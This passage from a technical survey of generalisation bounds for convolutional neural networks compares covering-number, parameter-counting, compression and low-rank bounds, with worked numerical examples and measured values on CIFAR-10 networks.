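As the filter $(1,1)$ illustrated, the spectral norm hardly depends on the size of the image. To see why, arrange the pixels in a ring. A wave that advances by an angle $\theta$ from one pixel to the next comes out as a wave of the same frequency, scaled by

$$|1+e^{i\theta}|=2\,|\cos(\theta/2)|.$$

The factor is largest for a constant input, where $\theta=0$, so the spectral norm is 2 for a ring of any length.

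With many channels, the layer acts on each frequency through a small matrix from input channels to output channels, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For a 32 by 32 map with 64 channels in and out, we compute the norms of 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of the norm of one matrix with 65,536 rows. Sedghi, Gupta and Long published this method in 2019. Graf and colleagues use it to limit the spectral norms during training, so their convolutions must have stride 1 and wrap-around edges.

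Graf and colleagues use a more flexible method, power iteration, to measure the spectral norms of trained networks. It starts with a random image, applies the convolution and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats, without ever storing the large matrix. The factor by which each round stretches the image before rescaling approaches the square of the spectral norm.

A limit on the spectral norm in terms of the filters would be simpler still. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, first use the Frobenius norm of the large matrix, which brings back the factor of 32, and they acknowledge that this is loose. For depthwise convolutions, where each filter reads a single channel, they give a tighter limit, the largest sum of absolute weights in any filter. A 3 by 3 filter with all weights equal to 1/3 reaches this limit. Its length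 is only 1, but its weights sum to 3 and it triples a constant image, so its spectral norm is 3.

### Covering the filters instead of the matrix

In *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) treat every patch of every image as a separate data point. A filter applies the same linear function to every patch, which is a short vector. With 1,024 patches per image, 50,000 images give 51.2 million data points.

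This helps only if the covering number grows slowly with the number of data points. Ledent and colleagues use a theorem that Tong Zhang proved in 2002. For linear functions with a weight vector of length at most $a$, on $n$ data points of length at most $b$, the covering number $N$ satisfies

$$\ln N\le\frac{36\,a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log_2\!\Big(\frac{8abn}{\varepsilon}+6n+1\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any data point, whereas Bartlett and colleagues summed the error over all images. Replacing 50,000 images with 51.2 million patches adds only 10 to the logarithm.

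To handle many filters at once, Ledent and colleagues join them into one long vector and pad each patch with zeros so that its inner product with that vector involves only one filter. This again increases the number of data points, but that number appears only inside the logarithm. The limit $a$ now applies to the Frobenius norm of the filters, which includes each filter once.

For deep networks they use the sum of filter lengths instead. Let $a_l$ be the sum, over the filters of layer $l$, of each filter's distance from its starting value. Let $B_{l-1}$ be the length of the longest patch that layer $l$ reads from any training image, and $w_l$ the number of positions left after pooling. The main term of the bound is $R/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms and constants, with

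$$R=\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}T_l^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad T_l=\frac{B_{l-1}\,a_l\,\sqrt{w_l}}{\gamma}\prod_{u=l+1}^{L}s_u\quad\text{for }l<L.$$

$T_l$ takes this form when the margin sets the strictest limit. The full theorem must also allow for new images whose hidden-layer patches are longer than those of the training images.

The bound depends on the last layer through its Frobenius norm. If there are 1,000 classes and each has a weight vector of length 1, this norm is about 31.6. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues instead uses the sum of the lengths, which is 1,000.

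The factor $\sqrt{w_l}$ appears when the proof moves from one layer to the next. The cover keeps the error at each position below $\varepsilon$, but the spectral norm of the next layer limits how much that layer can stretch the error vector across all positions. If the error is $\varepsilon$ at each of the $w_l$ positions, that vector has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_l}$. For a 32 by 32 map, $\sqrt{w_l}$ is 32, or 16 after 2 by 2 max pooling.

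Graf and colleagues point out that this factor offsets much of the reduction in the bound from measuring patches instead of images. If the squared length of a 32 by 32 image is spread evenly over its pixels, a 3 by 3 patch has 3/32 of the image's length. Multiplying by $\sqrt w=32$ gives a factor of 3 for the first layer, still far below the 1,024 for the large matrix. But $B_0$ is the maximum over all patches of all images, so a single image with almost all its length in one patch would raise the factor to nearly 32.

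Graf and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the sparsification argument of the 2017 covering proof. Their pieces are convolutions with a single non-zero weight, each of which shifts one input channel and copies it to one output channel. A layer with $p$ weights has $2p$ such pieces, counting both signs, however large the image is, and no piece makes its input longer. An average of about $q=b^2\|X\|^2/\varepsilon^2$ pieces is accurate enough, where $\|X\|$ now stands for the total length of the layer's inputs, so

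$$\ln N\le q\,\ln(2p).$$

To compute $b$, we measure the length of the vector of weights across the input channels at each cell of each filter, then add up these lengths. For $k$ by $k$ filters, the result is between 1 and $k$ times the sum of the lengths of the whole filters. Graf and colleagues found that it was close to $k$ times that sum in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. For 3 by 3 filters, this again gives a factor of about 3 instead of 1,024.

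The cover also extends to residual networks. To cover the sum of a block's layers and its shortcut (the input or a fixed function of it), we combine every entry on one list with every entry on the other, so the sizes of the lists multiply and the errors add. A fixed shortcut needs only one entry, so it does not lengthen the list, but it does raise the bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the spectral norms of the layers inside a block multiply to 1 and the shortcut is the input itself, the bound for the block is 2, and for eight such blocks in sequence it is 256.

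For a network without shortcuts, the norm-driven bound on the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is

$$R\le\frac4m+\frac{12H}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\ln(2p)}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lceil C_i^{2/3}\big\rceil\Big)^{3/2},\qquad C_i=\frac{4}{\gamma}\,\frac{\|X\|}{\sqrt m}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}s_l\Big)\frac{b_i}{s_i}.$$

Here $b_i$ measures the distance from the starting weights, $\|X\|$ is again the norm of the training images, $p$ is the number of weights in the largest layer, and $H=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}$ is about 11.4 for 50,000 images. The brackets mean rounding up, so every layer that has moved contributes at least 1 to the sum. With ten layers and 36,864 weights in the largest, the right-hand side is therefore at least about 65, however small the norms are.

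For fully connected layers, the formula almost reduces to that of Bartlett and colleagues. Graf and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the mistaken omission of rounding in Bartlett and colleagues' 2017 proof. The constant in Graf and colleagues' formula is a third larger.

### Counting the weights

Another way to count each filter once is to count its weights. A network's weights are a point in a $p$-dimensional space, where $p$ is now the total number of weights. Covering a ball of radius $r$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $(r/\varepsilon)^p$ points, and the logarithm of this number is $p\ln(r/\varepsilon)$. The norms affect only how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

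Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi developed this approach for convolutional networks at the same time as Ledent and colleagues and independently of them. If only layer $j$ changes, and the change has spectral norm $\Delta$ as a large matrix, then the output moves by at most

$$B\Big(\prod_{i\ne j}s_i\Big)\Delta,$$

where $B$ is the length of the image. Graf and colleagues show that Long and Sedghi's argument gives a generalisation gap of at most

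$$C\sqrt{\frac{p\,\ln\!\big(\lambda B\prod_i s_i\sum_i s_i\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, which for the ramp loss is proportional to $1/\gamma$. Doubling the spectral norms of ten layers multiplies the product by 1,024 but adds less than 8 to the logarithm.

Long and Sedghi's own theorem replaces the product of the layers' spectral norms with the distance from initialisation. They assume each layer starts with a spectral norm of at most $1+\nu$. If training then moves layer $i$ by $\beta_i$ in spectral norm, the logarithm of the product is at most $\nu L+\sum_i\beta_i$. The bound therefore grows with the square root of the total distance, $\sum_i\beta_i$.

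The drawback of this bound is the factor $\sqrt{p/m}$. For the small Inception network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, it is 5.7 before the logarithm and the constant are included. Ledent and colleagues object that this factor remains even if training barely changes the weights, whereas the main term of their own bound then goes to zero. Graf and colleagues add that the value of $C$ and the smallest sample size for which the theorem holds are not readily available, because the proof relies on an asymptotic result.

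Lin and Zhang count weights too, but cover the layers one at a time. For a layer with $c$ filters of $r$ weights each, applied at $n$ positions to inputs $Z$, they show that

$$\ln N\le c\,r\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{2a\sqrt n\,\|Z\|}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $a$ limits the Frobenius norm of the filters. The number of positions and the norms appear only inside the logarithm.

To combine the layers, Lin and Zhang take the spectral norms out of the logarithm by replacing $\ln(1+x)$ with $\sqrt x$, which is never smaller but can be much larger. When $x$ is a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the square root is 1,000. Their final bound therefore contains the fourth root of the product of spectral norms. If every layer has spectral norm 2, this root is 5.7 for ten layers and 1,024 for forty.

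Graf and colleagues obtain a parameter-driven bound from the same cover as their norm-driven one. An average of $q$ pieces depends only on how often each piece occurs in it. Each of the $2p$ pieces occurs between 0 and $q$ times, so there are at most $(1+q)^{2p}$ different averages, and

$$\ln N\le 2p\,\ln(1+q).$$

For a layer with 36,864 weights and $q=10{,}000$, the norm-driven count gives 112,000 and the parameter-driven count 679,000. If $q$ rises to a million because the norms are larger, the numbers become 11.2 million and 1.0 million. For the whole network, with $p_i$ weights in layer $i$, the parameter-driven bound is

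$$R\le\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}2p_i\Big(\ln\!\big(1+\lceil L^2C_i^2\rceil\big)+2.7\Big)}.$$

It keeps the spectral norms inside the logarithm, has explicit constants and holds for any sample size. Graf and colleagues observe that it favours narrow networks, while the norm-driven bound favours shallow ones.

### Locality without weight sharing

Ledent and colleagues' argument depends on weight sharing, because without it no single linear function acts on all the patches. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues prove a bound that uses only locality, so it also holds for networks with a different filter at each position.

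They modify the peeling proof of Golowich and colleagues, which treats each unit as if it could read the whole layer below. But a unit with a $k$ by $k$ filter reads only $k^2$ positions. Galanti and colleagues take out the norm of that unit's filter instead of the norm of the large matrix, and are left with a sum of $k^2$ squared terms, one for each position. The sum is at most $k^2$ times its largest term, so they can continue from a single position after multiplying by $k$. The filter width $k$ thus replaces $d/t$, the square root of the number of positions. For a convolutional network the result is

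$$R\le\frac{\rho\,P}{\sqrt m}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}k_l\Big)\Big(1+\sqrt{2\big(L\ln2+2\textstyle\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\ln k_l+\ln K\big)}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the product of the filters' Frobenius norms over all layers and $K$ is the number of classes. $P$ is the typical length (the root mean square over the training images) of the pixel for which this is largest. Without weight sharing, $\rho$ uses the largest filter norm at any position in each layer.

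Galanti and colleagues illustrate the gain with a row of $2^L$ pixels and filters that each cover two neighbouring positions without overlapping, so each layer halves the number of positions. If the image's norm is spread evenly across the pixels, each pixel's norm is small enough to cancel the growth from the filter sizes. For ten layers and 1,024 pixels, their bound is about six million times smaller than the bound of Golowich and colleagues applied to the large matrices.

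The cancellation fails for ordinary filters because they overlap. In a network with nine layers of 3 by 3 filters at a resolution of 32 by 32, followed by a fully connected layer, the product of the filter widths is $3^9$, or 19,683. An evenly spread image makes $P$ only 32 times smaller than the length of the image, which leaves a factor of about 615. This is far smaller than the $32^9$, or $3.5\times10^{13}$, that the large matrices would give, but it triples with every further layer.

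The Frobenius norms in $\rho$ add to this growth. A layer that copies 64 channels has filters with a combined Frobenius norm of 8, so each such layer multiplies the bound by $3\times8=24$, although it leaves the image unchanged. The bound also grows exponentially with depth in Galanti and colleagues' own experiments, which use 2 by 2 filters.

The proof ignores weight sharing, so the bound cannot reflect any benefit from it. Without sharing, the layer with 36,864 weights would have 37.7 million weights on a 32 by 32 map. A parameter-counting bound for that layer would rise by a factor of about 32, but Galanti and colleagues' bound would stay the same as long as no filter's norm exceeded that of the shared filter. Experiments are needed to tell whether sharing improves accuracy in practice.

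### When the spectral norm is enough

For general networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues showed that a limit on the spectral norm alone leaves a factor equal to the width. For a convolutional hidden layer with one filter and a linear output, they prove that the factor disappears. Let $S$ limit the spectral norm of the large matrix, $b$ the length of the output weights and $B$ the length of the images, and let $O$ be the largest number of patches that contain the same pixel. With ReLU units, the Rademacher complexity is at most $\varepsilon$ once the number of examples reaches

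$$2\,O\,\Big(\frac{b\,S\,B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

For a 3 by 3 filter with stride 1, $O$ is 9, so the factor in front is 18 for any image size. By contrast, the number of examples needed for a general layer grows in proportion to its number of hidden units, which is 1,024 for a 32 by 32 map.

The difference arises because every row of a convolution's matrix contains the same filter, whereas the lower bound for general layers used a matrix of random signs, whose rows all differ. No row's Euclidean norm can exceed the matrix's spectral norm, so $S$ also limits the norm of the filter, which is the only part of the hidden layer that can vary.

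Vardi and colleagues also analyse a hidden layer followed by max or average pooling over all positions instead of a linear output. The number of examples needed then depends on the length of the longest patch and the logarithm of the number of positions. They prove that this logarithm is unavoidable with max pooling.

Both results assume a single filter. With many filters, limiting the spectral norm is not enough in general, because a convolution over a one-pixel image is a fully connected layer, and the earlier lower bound applies to such layers. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to deeper networks.

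### What remains in the bounds

The table shows how each bound on the error depends on the network, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Bound | Measure of the filters | Product of spectral norms | Number of weights | Image or patch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, on the large matrix | Sum of distances from the start | In full | Logarithm | $(d/t)^2$ |
| Ledent and colleagues | Sum of distances from the start | Layers above, in full | Logarithm | $\sqrt{w}$ times the longest patch |
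| Graf and colleagues, norm-driven | Distances from the start, summed over filter cells | In full | Logarithm | None |
| Graf and colleagues, parameter-driven | The same, inside a logarithm | Inside a logarithm | Square root | None |
| Long and Sedghi | Spectral distance from the start, square root | Replaced by that distance | Square root | None |
| Lin and Zhang | Frobenius norm, fourth root | Fourth root | Square root | Fourth root of $d/t$ |
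| Galanti and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | None | None | Product of filter widths |
| Vardi and colleagues, one hidden layer and one filter | Spectral norm | One layer only | None | Square root of the overlap $O$ |

No bound for deep networks in the table avoids both the number of weights and a product over the layers. Ledent and colleagues explain that they made the opposite choice from Long and Sedghi about which quantities to put inside the logarithm, and that the advantages of the two proofs cannot be combined, because putting the norms inside leaves the number of weights outside, and vice versa.

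The norm-driven bounds still use the spectral norms of the large matrices, although Ledent and colleagues can drop some rows because of pooling. Counting each filter once does not reduce these norms. The 3 by 3 filter with weights of 1/3 triples a constant image but shrinks a checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ to a third of its length. The product of spectral norms includes a factor of 3 for this filter whichever pattern the layer receives, so ten such layers contribute a factor of 59,049.

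## Proofs that use the trained network's behaviour on its data

The proofs so far assume that every layer stretches its input by the largest factor it can. In the earlier example, ten layers with spectral norm 2 stretched real images by a factor of only 1.2 each, so this assumption made the bound 165 times larger. One could instead measure the actual stretch on the training images, but the standard proof fixes a class of networks before anyone sees the data, and a stretch measured on the training images may not hold for new ones. Several later proofs avoid this problem, but each has a drawback. Others use a pattern that training tends to produce in the weights.

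### Compressing a network that damps noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) injected random noise into the layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the norm of the layer's normal input. Relative to the signal, it shrank rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

To see how a layer can damp noise, take a matrix $W$ and an input $x$. Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of $W$ at $x$ as

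$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Wx\|^2}.$$

A matrix that rotates a vector of 1,000 numbers has a sensitivity of 1,000 and leaves the relative sizes of noise and signal unchanged. A matrix that responds to only one direction has a sensitivity of 1 when $x$ points in that direction. Random noise is spread over all 1,000 directions, so this matrix removes 99.9% of the noise's squared length relative to the signal's. The layer cushion $\mu_i$ is one over the square root of layer $i$'s sensitivity on the training image where that sensitivity is highest.

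A network that damps noise can tolerate a crude copy of its weights. Before seeing the data, we draw $k$ matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ whose entries are random plus and minus ones. For each, we record $\langle W,M_j\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, and rebuild the layer as

$$\hat W=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle W,M_j\rangle\,M_j .$$

The expected value of $\hat W$ is $W$, and the error behaves much like Gaussian noise, which the layers above then damp. The random matrices do not depend on the data, so the layer now has only $k$ parameters. A parameter-counting bound for the compressed network gives

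$$\text{true error}\le\text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{c\,L\,\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

The left side is the error of the compressed network, while the right side uses the original network's margins. The vector $f(x)$ contains the original network's scores for a training image $x$, and $c$ is the largest factor by which the ReLU shortens a hidden vector. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ measures how well the layers above layer $i$ damp noise.

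This bound replaces the product of spectral norms with the length of the actual scores. With images of length 1, that is 6.2 instead of 1,024 in the ten-layer example. The remaining sum acts as an effective number of parameters. If each layer rotates a vector of 1,000 numbers, and we ignore the ReLU, both squared cushions are 1/1,000, so each layer adds a million to the sum, which equals its number of weights. Compression therefore helps only if the layers amplify the directions in which real images lie more than other directions.

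The proof also requires the compression error to switch few ReLU units on or off, and this condition becomes stricter in proportion to depth. A single unusual training image can greatly reduce a cushion, but we can ignore a small fraction of the images if we add that fraction to the bound.

### Compressing filters that are already shared

Convolutional layers are harder to compress because they already have few weights. Compressing each copy of a filter separately would multiply the number of parameters by the number of positions, which is 1,024 for a 32 by 32 map. Compressing the filter once and reusing it avoids this, but the errors at different positions are then correlated. Averaging over all 1,024 positions would shrink independent errors by a factor of 32, but it would not reduce the error on an image of uniform colour, because the error would be the same at every position.

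Arora and colleagues compromise by using $p$-wise independence. They generate a compressed filter for every position so that any $p$ of these filters are statistically independent, although larger groups are not. This takes $p$ times as many parameters as a single compressed filter, and $p$ needs to grow only logarithmically.

The convolutional theorem multiplies each term in the sum by $\beta^2\lceil k/t\rceil^2$, where $k$ is now the filter width and $t$ the stride. For 3 by 3 filters with stride 1, this factor is $9\beta^2$. $\beta$ measures how unevenly the pixels of a hidden layer influence the layers above, and it is large if one pixel has far more influence than the rest.

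Arora and colleagues calculated an effective number of parameters for layers of VGG-19, leaving out depth, logarithms and constants. The result was around 1% of the actual number in some later layers, but more than four times the actual number in two early layers.

### From the compressed network back to the original

The theorem of Arora and colleagues bounds only the error of the compressed network. The original network agrees with the compressed one on the training images, but they might disagree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) removes this limitation for fully connected networks.

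They define the cushions and the other measured quantities separately for each image. The random compression must then preserve the scores, with probability at least $1-1/m$, on any image whose measured quantities lie within given limits, whether or not it is in the training set. The limits depend on the training images, so Grønlund and colleagues lay a grid over the possible limits, as the 2017 covering proof does for the norms.

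If $\Delta$ is roughly the square of Arora and colleagues' complexity term and $S$ is the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, the original network satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le S+O\big(\sqrt{S\,\Delta}+\Delta\big).$$

When $S$ is zero, the complexity term is $\Delta$ instead of $\sqrt\Delta$, which is an improvement only if $\Delta$ is below 1. For example, if $\Delta$ is 0.01, the term is 0.01 instead of 0.1. The factor for depth and the condition on switching units remain. Grønlund and colleagues state that the convolutional result also extends to the original network, but they do not give details.

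### Putting the measurements into the loss

In 2019, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma found a way to use measured quantities by changing the loss instead of compressing the network. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the simplest version of this method to deal with the length of the images.

Suppose a proof requires every image to have length at most $b$. We define an augmented loss that equals the ordinary loss on images of length up to $b$, and equals 1, the maximum, on longer ones. All networks have the same augmented loss on the longer images, so a cover only has to account for differences between networks on the others. The augmented loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the ordinary loss. If we set $b$ to the length of the longest training image, the two losses agree on the whole training set.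 The bound can then use this measured length, even though some new images may be longer.

The same method works for hidden layers, but the cover must approximate the lengths of the hidden vectors as well as the scores. These lengths depend on the weights, so a network may stay within the limit while its nearest neighbour in the cover exceeds it.

The convolutional bound that Ledent and colleagues proved in 2019 uses this method, which is why it can contain the longest patch measured on the training images. For one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, the first layer's term in that bound is, in the notation used earlier,

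$$T_1=B_0\,a_1\max\Big(\frac1{b_1},\frac{\sqrt{w_1}\,a_*}{\gamma}\Big).$$

The new quantities are $b_1$, a limit that the hidden vectors have to meet only on the training images, and $a_*$, the length of the longest class weight vector. The cover of the first layer must be accurate enough to preserve the margins, which gives $\sqrt{w_1}\,a_*/\gamma$, and to keep the hidden vectors near their limit, which gives $1/b_1$. The second requirement comes from the augmented loss and has no effect if the first is stricter.

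When we cover one layer of a deeper network, we can replace the spectral norms of the layers below it with measured activation lengths, but we still need the spectral norms of the layers above it. In the ten-layer example, images of length 1 have length 2.5 when they reach the sixth layer, while the spectral norms only bound that length by 32. A covering error in the sixth layer may still double in each of the four layers above it. The first layer has no layers below it, so its term does not shrink.

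Removing the upper factors as well requires knowing how strongly the scores react to small changes in a hidden layer. Wei and Ma measure this through derivatives at the training images and add limits on these derivatives to the loss. Ledent and colleagues point out that the result requires smooth activation functions. This excludes the usual convolutional networks, which use the ReLU. The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the weights can switch a unit on and change the derivatives abruptly. Two networks with nearly equal scores may then have very different derivatives, so a cover of the scores need not cover the derivatives.

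Ledent and colleagues adapt the method to shared filters and replace the spectral norms with a Lipschitz constant measured on the data. Ledent, Alves and Lei note that the 2019 bound can also depend on depth through the logarithm of a product of $L$ norms. This logarithm can grow in proportion to $L$, which adds a factor of $\sqrt L$ to the bound, or about 3 for ten layers.

### Noise that must not switch any unit

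In a 2019 ICLR paper, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave a PAC-Bayes proof that needs the noise in the weights to be harmless only on the training images. The earlier PAC-Bayes proof needs it to be harmless on every possible input. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the conditions that make the noise harmless on the training images also hold on most new images. Their bound applies to the original network without noise and does not contain the product of spectral norms.

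The bound now includes a factor of one over the smallest pre-activation in absolute value, where a pre-activation is the number a unit passes to its ReLU. If the noise switches no unit on or off, the network stays linear around each training image and its derivatives do not change. We can then track the noise from layer to layer using measured quantities. But the noise must be smaller than the smallest pre-activation, and smaller noise means a larger KL divergence.

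This factor could be enormous in a convolutional network. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 map has 65,536 units, so 50,000 images produce 3.3 billion pre-activations in that layer alone. If their absolute values were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about $3\times10^{-10}$. The proof avoids a product that grows with depth, but its bound depends on a minimum that shrinks as we add units and images.

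### Counting large directions and measuring small ones

Low rank offers another way to reduce the product of norms. Every matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the factors of this stretch are its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$. The largest is the spectral norm, the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. The Schatten quasi-norm with index $p$ is defined by

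$$\|W\|_p^p=\sum_i\sigma_i^p .$$

The sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to the power $p$, is the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$ and approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01 has rank 1,000, but the sum is 10.1 for $p=2$, 19.9 for $p=1$ and 109 for $p=0.5$.

Training may favour such matrices. In a network of $L$ linear layers without activation functions, the layers multiply to a single matrix $A$. Ledent, Alves and Lei quote a theorem that, for a given $A$, the smallest possible sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms is $L\|A\|_{2/L}^{2/L}$. Weight decay penalises this sum, so with ten layers it acts like a penalty on $A$ with $p=2/L=0.2$, which favours low rank. Other work finds a similar tendency in networks with activation functions under certain conditions.

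To use this in a bound, Ledent, Alves and Lei choose a threshold $\tau$ and split each matrix in two. The part with singular values above $\tau$ has low rank, so they count its free parameters. A matrix of rank $r$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns has only about $(n+d)r$ of these. The part with singular values below $\tau$ may have full rank but has a small Frobenius norm, so they use a norm-based cover for it.

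Suppose the inputs have length 1, and the later layers are so sensitive that the cover needs an accuracy of 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the covering number for this matrix is about 10 million if we use only the norm, and one million if we count all the weights. Splitting the matrix gives 20,000 for the ten large singular values and 99,000 for the rest, or 119,000 in total.

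The theorem uses the Schatten quasi-norm instead of the singular values themselves. If $\|W\|_p\le a$, at most $(a/\tau)^p$ singular values can exceed $\tau$, and the squared Frobenius norm of the rest is at most $\tau^2\min(n,d)$. Balancing the two costs for accuracy $\varepsilon$ gives a covering number $N$ with

$$\ln N\lesssim(n+d)\Big(\frac{a\,b}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2p/(p+2)},$$

up to logarithms, where $b$ limits the length of the inputs. At $p=0$ the exponent vanishes, so $\varepsilon$ and the norms affect the result only through the logarithms.

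### Why convolutional layers gain less from low rank

For a convolutional network, let $A_i$ be the matrix of filters in layer $i$, with one row for each of its $u_i$ filters and one column for each of the $d_i$ numbers in a patch. Each weight occurs in it once. With an augmented loss, the main term of the bound is

$$\Big(\frac L\gamma\Big)^{p/(p+2)}\sqrt{\frac Lm}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(B_{i-1}\prod_{j=i}^{L}s_j\Big)^{\frac{2p_i}{p_i+2}}\Big(\frac{\|A_i\|_{p_i}^{p_i}}{s_i^{p_i}}\Big)^{\frac{2}{p_i+2}}(u_i+d_i)\,n_i^{\frac{p_i}{p_i+2}}\right]^{1/2},$$

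where $s_j$ is the spectral norm of the large matrix, $B_{i-1}$ is the length of the longest training patch that layer $i$ reads (or 1 if that is larger), and $n_i$ is the number of outputs of the layer, set to 1 for the last layer. Each layer has its own index $p_i$ between 0 and 2, and $p$ is the largest of them. We may choose the indices after training.

A lower index $p_i$ weakens the effect of the spectral norms. If their product is 1,024, they contribute a factor of 32 at $p_i=2$, 1.9 at $p_i=0.2$ and 1 at $p_i=0$. But a lower index also gives small singular values more weight, and at $p_i=0$ every nonzero one counts in full, however small.

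At $p_i=0$, a layer contributes $(u_i+d_i)$ times its rank. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3 by 3 on 64 channels has $u_i+d_i=640$ and a rank of at most 64. At full rank, it contributes 40,960, slightly more than its 36,864 weights, so the result improves on parameter counting only if the rank is 57 or less. A fully connected layer of 1,000 by 1,000 with rank 57 contributes 114,000, about a ninth of its number of weights.

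Higher indices also increase the bound more for convolutional layers. Ledent, Alves and Lei point out that these layers have larger spectral norms because each filter acts on many patches. The factor with $n_i$ also grows with the index. On a 32 by 32 map with 64 channels, it is 1.7 at $p_i=0.2$ and 16 at $p_i=2$. In a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, the best index tended to be moderate for the fully connected layers but was 0 for the convolutional ones, so the result for the convolutional layers was a parameter count adjusted for rank.

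The bound has other weaknesses. It contains an extra term of $\sqrt{L^3/m}$, which is 0.14 for ten layers and 50,000 images, before logarithms and constants. The explicit version for fully connected networks multiplies the main term by $480\ln(m)/\sqrt m$, or 23 for the same number of images. The bound also usually works best when the weights are measured from zero rather than from their starting values, so it loses most of the benefit of weights staying close to initialisation. Ledent, Alves and Lei acknowledge that it is vacuous for large networks unless the bound is aggressively optimised. They add that most research on this tendency finds low rank in the activations, whereas their proof needs it in the weights.

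### Bounds below 1 for shallow networks

For networks with a single hidden layer, the main obstacle is width, since there is no long product of norms to remove. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) reduces the dependence on width to a logarithm while still measuring the hidden weights by their distance from initialization.

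Let hidden unit $j$ have incoming weights $w_j$, starting weights $w_j^{0}$ and output weight $v_j$. Lei and Xie measure the change with a path norm,

$$\kappa=\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{0}\|.$$

Earlier bounds used the product of two Frobenius norms, that of the output weights and that of the change in the hidden weights. For a network with one output, this product is never smaller than the path norm. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden units, each with an output weight of 0.01, and training changes the hidden weights of only one unit, by a distance of 1. The product is 1, but the path norm is 0.01. If training had changed the weights of all units equally, with the same total Frobenius norm, both would be 1.

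For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and ReLU units, the generalisation gap is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\|v\|}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{0}\cdot x_i)^2}+\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The first term is the complexity of training only the output weights on top of the random starting units. The second is the complexity added by moving the hidden units. To bound it, Lei and Xie group the units by how far they have moved, with each group's range twice as wide as the one before. They divide each unit's change in output by the distance it moved, which leaves functions of similar complexity in every group. The resulting bound depends on the number of units and groups only through a logarithm. The proof does not require a smooth activation function, so it avoids the main drawback of Wei and Ma's approach.

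Lei and Xie calculated the bound with all its constants for networks with up to 262,144 hidden units. The networks were trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, or aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. The bound was below 1 in every case, although the largest network had more than 200 million weights and only 13,007 training images. But guessing between two equally common classes already gives an error of 0.5, so a bound just below 1 doesn't guarantee that a network is more accurate than guessing.

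These networks also differ greatly from deep convolutional ones. Each hidden unit reads the whole flattened image, so the proof uses neither locality nor weight sharing. If we treated a convolutional layer this way, a filter applied at 1,024 positions would count as 1,024 hidden units. Training would change all of them together, so the path norm would include the same change 1,024 times.

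## Measurements: bounds computed on trained convolutional networks

To compute a norm-based bound, researchers train a network in the usual way, measure its norms and margins, and insert them into the formula. The formulas assume limits on the norms that are fixed in advance. Extending them to measured norms adds logarithmic terms, which the comparisons below mostly leave out. Unless stated otherwise, the values here are upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity $R$ of the ramp losses. The bound on the true error contains $2R$, so it is vacuous once $R$ reaches 0.5.

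### Networks trained in the usual way

Graf and colleagues evaluated twelve formulas on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with six layers and one with eleven. Both networks have 256 filters in each convolutional layer and fitted the training images. Their test accuracies were 72.5% and 77.9%, so the generalisation gaps were about 0.28 and 0.22. All twelve formulas gave values above 1 for both networks.

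The parameter-driven bound of Graf and colleagues and the bound of Lin and Zhang, which both depend mainly on the number of weights, gave the smallest values. Even these values are far too large to be useful. The six-layer network has about 2.4 million weights and the eleven-layer network about 5.3 million. With 50,000 images, the parameter-driven bound is at least about 190 for the first and 280 for the second, whatever the norms are.

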